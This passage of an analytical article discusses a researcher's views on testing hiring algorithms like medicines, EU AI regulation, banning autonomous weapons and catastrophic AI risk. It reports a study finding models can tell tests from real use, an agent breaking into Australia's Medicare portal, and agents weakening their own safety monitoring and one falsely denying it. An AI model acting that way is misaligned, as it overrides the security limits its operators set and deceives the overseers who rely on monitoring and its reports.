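An inspector would first specify what the tool is for, such as ranking applications for accounting jobs in Spain, just as a regulator approves a drug for a particular illness. The inspector would then test the tool on applications that were not used to train it. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and a panel that cannot see names finds the two groups equally qualified. The tool shortlists 100 men and 70 women, or 20% and 14%. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that American regulators have used since 1978 as a rough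 warning sign. The inspector should also compare the tool with recruiters working without it, as doctors compare a new drug with the existing treatment. If the recruiters shortlist 95 men and 75 women from the same applications, the tool has widened the gap.

Testing whether the tool picks good accountants is harder. The company knows how its employees performed, but not how the applicants it rejected would have. A drug trial avoids this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random. The nearest equivalent is to interview a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected and have the interviewers rate them without knowing the tool's result.

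A tool can also be unfair to people by treating everyone the same. The Spanish project IA+Igual, which checks algorithms used in the labour market, found that digital equality is itself a risk, according to The Standard CIO's *¿Puede la Inteligencia Artificial superar el problema de los sesgos* (2025). Marisa Cruzado told the magazine that AI tends by design to make people uniform, which can exclude groups that need particular attention. A tool that marks down every two-year gap in a career applies the same rule to everyone, but it disadvantages people who were ill or looking after children. To test for the weakness Martínez describes, the inspector should include applicants with unusual careers and foreign degrees, and count how often the tool passes them to a person instead of giving them a low score.

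The comic also shows why a laboratory test is not enough. The tool changed the judgement of the manager who was supposed to supervise it. That side effect would appear only after months of use, so inspectors would have to return, much as drug regulators collect reports of harm after approval.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A general-purpose model is harder to test before release than a hiring tool because it has no single stated purpose and can be used for thousands. A recruiter can paste 50 applications into a chatbot and ask for the best five, even though nobody sold it as a hiring system that an inspector could have tested. Inspectors could never finish approving the model for every possible use, but refusing to approve it for any use would amount to a ban.

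A pill also contains the same molecule five years after its approval, whereas companies change their AI models every few months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, which is close to chance. A hiring tool built on such a model could change in the same way without its seller altering it. By the end of a year-long trial, the tested version would no longer be in use.

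Unlike a drug, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested, and it may behave better during the test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether language models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

The hiring product could still be tested despite these objections. A regulator could require the seller to keep to one version of the underlying model and repeat a shorter test before each change. Medical devices may be the better comparison, since their makers also release new versions. Martinez and Casanovas (2024) discuss the AI Act alongside the EU's regulation on medical devices in *Ética e IA, Ley europea de la IA*, slides for a talk on ethics and the new European law. They quote an account in which software that diagnoses patients needs an outside assessment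 and therefore counts as high-risk AI.

The slides are the nearest thing to a later statement from her on regulation, though they do not show which of the two speakers wrote what. In them, the speakers ask whether everything should depend on the goodwill and skill of the companies, and whether a user should bear all the responsibility for knowing when to rely on AI. For Europe, they answer that the balance has moved from ethics to law. They point to checks before use, the CE mark that products carry, and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. An organisation must update that assessment when circumstances change, which suits software better than a single approval does.

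The Act also lists hiring tools as high-risk, but the makers of most of these tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. No drug regulator would accept this for a new medicine, and it falls short of the state inspection Martínez wanted in 2022. That year, she praised Europe's debate for including many groups but would not say that the resulting rules were adequate or efficient.

The later record has even less on generative AI. The text of the slides does not use the term, but it covers general-purpose models and quotes the Act's requirement that their makers document them and inform the companies that build on them. A hiring firm would at least learn something about the model inside its product. She took part in a debate on regulation in July 2025, but *On the false election between regulation and innovation* (Casanovas, 2025) contains a reworked version of Casanovas's answers,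 not hers.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a paper from the same summer that an author listing credits partly to her, offers public bodies a common structure for auditing and comparing the tests that others run on AI systems. It describes existing methods but sets no standard for passing. An official could use it to discover that a company had tested its hiring tool only on recent graduates, but would still have to decide whether to keep the tool off the market.

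## Present harms, autonomous weapons and catastrophic risk

Martínez would allow a hiring tool on the market once it had passed its tests, but she wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without human intervention. She and Rodríguez called for one before anyone could build such a weapon. Although parts of her work suggest otherwise, she is therefore not one of the critics of AI who would deal with present harms and leave uncertain dangers for later.

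### How she ranks the risks

Near the end of their article, Martínez and Rodríguez report that some scientists see black-box systems that make everyday civilian decisions as a more urgent problem than the long-term debate about killer robots. They do not say whether they agree. Their own closing remark about the urgency of opacity and bias compares the faults of existing systems, and by their account the weapons did not yet exist, so the remark does not mean that biased software matters more than weapons.

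Two of their eight proposals concern weapons: the ban, and a treaty with a UN agency to enforce it. The other six apply to AI in general and include ethics codes, ethics teaching for future programmers, and a procedure for deciding whether a new AI product should go on sale. They don't rank the proposals by importance.

They also see manipulation and violence as connected. The article opens with the Cambridge Analytica scandal and moves on to weapons by remarking that, if subtle manipulation does not satisfy corporate greed, violence is always available. This remark is more rhetoric than argument. Their image of a driverless car packed with explosives is more persuasive, because it shows how easily a civilian product can become a weapon.

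### The case for an early ban

Their definition excludes missiles and drones that a person controls remotely, because a person still makes every decision to attack. An autonomous weapon would find and identify a target and use force against it on its own, and might change its behaviour as it learned. Engineers could in principle add such autonomy to any conventional weapon. The two authors admit that autonomy is hard to define, but they warn that waiting for an exact definition before banning anything leads to inaction, even though it sounds sensible.

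Some of their objections come from the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. They ask how a programmer could turn either rule into instructions. An image recognition system could use uniforms to find soldiers, but surrendering soldiers wear them too. They also ask whether the commander, the operator who switched the weapon on, or the programmer would be responsible for a mistake.

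Martínez and Rodríguez use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to explain why the ban has to come early. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joined had to give up the option of having nuclear weapons. Martínez and Rodríguez object that these five claimed a right to the weapons simply because they had tested them first.

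A late ban on autonomous weapons would probably have the same result, because states that already had the weapons would sign only if they could keep them. Equal terms are easier to agree on before any state has them, when none has an arsenal to protect or can be sure of winning the arms race.

The reasoning is good, but the nuclear treaty is a mixed example. It was late and unequal, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons more than half a century later, so a late agreement can still achieve a lot. María Pía Devoto, who hosted the campaign's 2020 meeting in Buenos Aires, wanted a preventive ban like the 1995 one on blinding laser weapons, Notife reported. That is a closer precedent, but armies gave up little by accepting that ban, since blinding lasers were a narrow kind of weapon that few of them needed.

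The treaty that Martínez and Rodríguez propose would be hard to enforce. It would ban states from developing autonomous weapons and allow AI only for peaceful purposes. Taken literally, the second rule would also outlaw military software that plans supply routes or finds mines, and few armies would accept that. An international AI agency under the UN would check that states complied, much as nuclear inspectors do.

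Martínez said that code is freely available and that these projects need no large investment, which gives good reason to doubt that such checks would work. The UN advisory body that she later joined made a similar point in its final report, published in September 2024. It said that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, will probably be inexpensive to build and easy to hide. A treaty could still stop large arms makers from selling the weapons openly, but it would do much less to stop a small group with a few drones and a downloaded program.

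### When she thought the weapons would arrive

Martínez quickly revised her estimate of when autonomous weapons would be possible. According to the joint article, from about 2018, science was not yet advanced enough to build them but would be in the coming decades. In February 2020 she said that people could already make them with the money and computing power available. In her 2022 chapter for Lazzarini and colleagues, she wrote that autonomous weapons already existed and were deciding matters of life and death, despite all the limitations she had described.

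A difference in definition may explain part of the change. Under the joint article's definition, an autonomous weapon had to combine and coordinate several tasks by itself, while the 2022 sentence gives no definition or example. Martínez may have been thinking of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya called it an autonomous weapon in an account of attacks on retreating fighters in 2020, but did not establish that it had killed anyone without an operator.

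If she was right in 2022, the argument from the nuclear treaty would not hold for much longer, because some states would come to the negotiations with weapons they wanted to keep. She does not discuss this problem in the chapter. She could still argue for limiting the weapons' use and spread, but that is a weaker demand than the one she and Rodríguez had made.

Martínez spoke at the opening press conference of the 2020 meeting with the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and others. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires*, the speakers warned that autonomous weapons could deepen existing inequalities and be used for gender-based violence. The warning would connect the weapons to her argument about bias, but the campaign credits it to the panel as a whole.

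The more technical objection is certainly hers. The weapons would run on software that people can hack and that contains programming errors, and an error in a weapon would cause a disaster. Unlike one soldier's bad judgement, a fault in a program is present in every weapon that runs it.

### Does the same reasoning cover other catastrophes?

Martínez and Rodríguez ask how far anyone can measure the risks of a technology that may never be possible. Sceptics put the same question to people who fear that humans will lose control of very capable AI. On weapons, Martínez and Rodríguez favour acting despite this uncertainty, and they want the ethical analysis to come before the technology or at least alongside it. This position is hard to reconcile with Martínez's 2022 advice to legislators to keep artificial general intelligence out of their debates.

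She could defend the difference by saying that autonomous weapons needed only techniques close to those engineers already had, whereas AGI needed new ones. This was a fair reason to worry about weapons first, but not to ignore AGI. A better defence is that civilians would lose little from a ban on autonomous weapons, while a ban on more capable AI would also take away its uses in medicine and science. Her precautionary argument therefore supports early research and monitoring for other catastrophic risks, and perhaps an agency, but a ban would need further reasons.

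In their joint article, Martínez and Rodríguez say that AI differs from earlier technologies because its makers can build moral codes into it that restrict what it does. They think scientists have a duty to work on this and to make sure that others cannot easily manipulate a system into breaking its principles. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk do much the same work, which they call "alignment".

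In 2022 Martínez added that AI systems do not have to be very intelligent to harm the world and society. The biased systems and crude weapons she has in mind prove her right. But greater intelligence could still make AI more dangerous, just as a car that can kill a pedestrian at 30 kilometres an hour is more dangerous at 100.

Her 2020 dismissal of conscious machines with their own goals has a similar gap. A machine can be dangerous without consciousness or goals of its own, because it can pursue a goal that people gave it in a way they did not want. A robot vacuum cleaner whose only goal is a clean floor would achieve it better by locking the family out of the house. It is harmless because it cannot work the lock, but a more capable robot could.

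The main risk in judging AI by the systems already in use is overlooking the harm that much more capable ones could do. A regulator can find the harm from a biased hiring tool in last year's applications, but a much more capable system leaves no such record before it does damage, and by then thousands of companies may depend on it.

People who work on present harms reply that attention is limited. When a parliament debates human extinction, it has less time for people who need help now, such as a woman wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.

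Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this reply in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weak evidence about parliaments, which have to divide their time between issues.

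Two incidents from 2026 are hard to place on either side. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026).

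In October, OpenAI described the other case, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so. ABC News (October 2026), in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", reported that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The Medicare breach was a present harm, since a system already running violated the security of a public service. It was also a small example of the loss of control that some people fear. A machine did the hacking, whereas in 2020 Martínez worried that people would hack the machines. Neither case was a catastrophe or depended on a conscious machine. They support her view that AI can cause harm before superintelligence exists, but they also make it harder to leave loss of control out of a debate about present systems.

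### The pause letter and the Montevideo Declaration

There is no known statement from after 2023 in which Martínez herself ranks these risks, though she may well have made one. Her 2024 slides, written jointly with Casanovas, mainly concern ethics and European law. HCSS published her biography, which suggests some connection with its work on military AI, but the biography does not describe her role or show her current view of autonomous weapons.

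Her opinion of the best-known appeal of 2023 is also unclear. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The director of IIIA-CSIC signed it, but this did not commit the institute's researchers, and she may not yet have moved to Barcelona. Like the letter, her case against autonomous weapons calls for a halt before the dangerous technology exists. She could still consistently reject the pause, since it covered a technology with many civilian uses.

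Latin American researchers issued the Montevideo Declaration in the same month. A later regional text, the *Declaración de Santiago*, dates it to 10 March, before the pause letter of 22 March. It therefore could not have been a reply to that letter, although Massare (2023) calls it one in *Automatización y dependencia*. According to Massare, both groups feared uncontrolled development. The Latin American researchers also demanded that AI respect human rights and cultural differences, that it not deepen inequality, and that countries keep their sovereignty when they adopt it.

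One signatory, Fernando Schapachnik, was director of the Fundación Sadosky, where Martínez had coordinated the AI programme. He told Massare that AI systems need validation in advance, and he cited the pharmaceutical industry as proof that regulation and innovation can coexist. Martínez had made a similar comparison between AI and medicines a year earlier. IHU Unisinos (2023) names twelve signatories, not including her, and mentions dozens more, so it is unclear whether she signed.

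The list does show that the two appeals did not come from opposing camps, since Stuart Russell signed both. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, helped make the film about killer drones that Martínez and Rodríguez mention.

### What the UN advisory body concluded

The UN advisory body's reports bear Martínez's name, but according to a note in the final one, it represents a majority consensus and no member has to endorse every point. The members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for exposing offensive content in image collections used to train AI.

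The interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), looked at risks by their origin, such as technical faults, misuse, and people's excessive trust in machines. It then sorted them by who or what is vulnerable, because the body's members thought no list of AI risks could stay complete. For example, software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again may threaten one person's right to a fair trial, treat a whole group unfairly, and weaken public trust in the courts.

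In the final report the members reduced six headings to four: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. They wanted governments to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. Autonomous weapons come up twice, as a threat to people's physical safety and as a threat to national and international security.

This approach suits discrimination, which affects some people more than others, but not loss of control, which would endanger everyone. Neither classification has an entry for loss of control. Elsewhere, in 2023, the members mentioned a possible existential threat and noted the debate over whether and how to assess it. They also cited the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty should not paralyse governments. Martínez and Rodríguez had reasoned similarly about weapons.

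For the final report, the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. It asked how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The table gives the five harms that worried the most respondents, followed by the two that worried the fewest.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
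|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems, such as loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

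These answers match Martínez's priorities, with weapons and discrimination far above loss of control, but the ranking is largely a result of the question's 18-month limit. An expert who saw a serious chance of losing control of AI in 2035 had no reason to report concern about the next 18 months. That period ended in November 2025, seven months before the Medicare breach. The sample was also not random, because the office invited people from its own and the advisory body's networks, then added people whom the first respondents recommended.

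Respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean were more concerned about AI in armed conflict than those from the Western group of countries, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. Only 30 respondents came from the region, though, so a few different answers would have changed its average noticeably.

On weapons, the members' position was close to what Martínez and Rodríguez had wanted. They noted that 120 states supported a new treaty, and they urged governments to heed the call by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross to finish negotiations by 2026. They also wanted to outlaw relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously.

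They did not recommend the UN agency. They thought that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of inspection and enforcement, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They would reconsider if, for example, developers were about to build systems that nobody could control. But they warned that, because of AI's speed and opacity, it could be too late to respond once a threat had emerged, which is a reason to set up an agency before then.

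They recommended an international scientific panel instead. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. A panel can assess dangers but cannot inspect a laboratory or enforce a treaty. The advisory body's final report does not record what individual members argued, so Martínez may have accepted the panel as a first step, argued for more, or changed her mind since the joint article.
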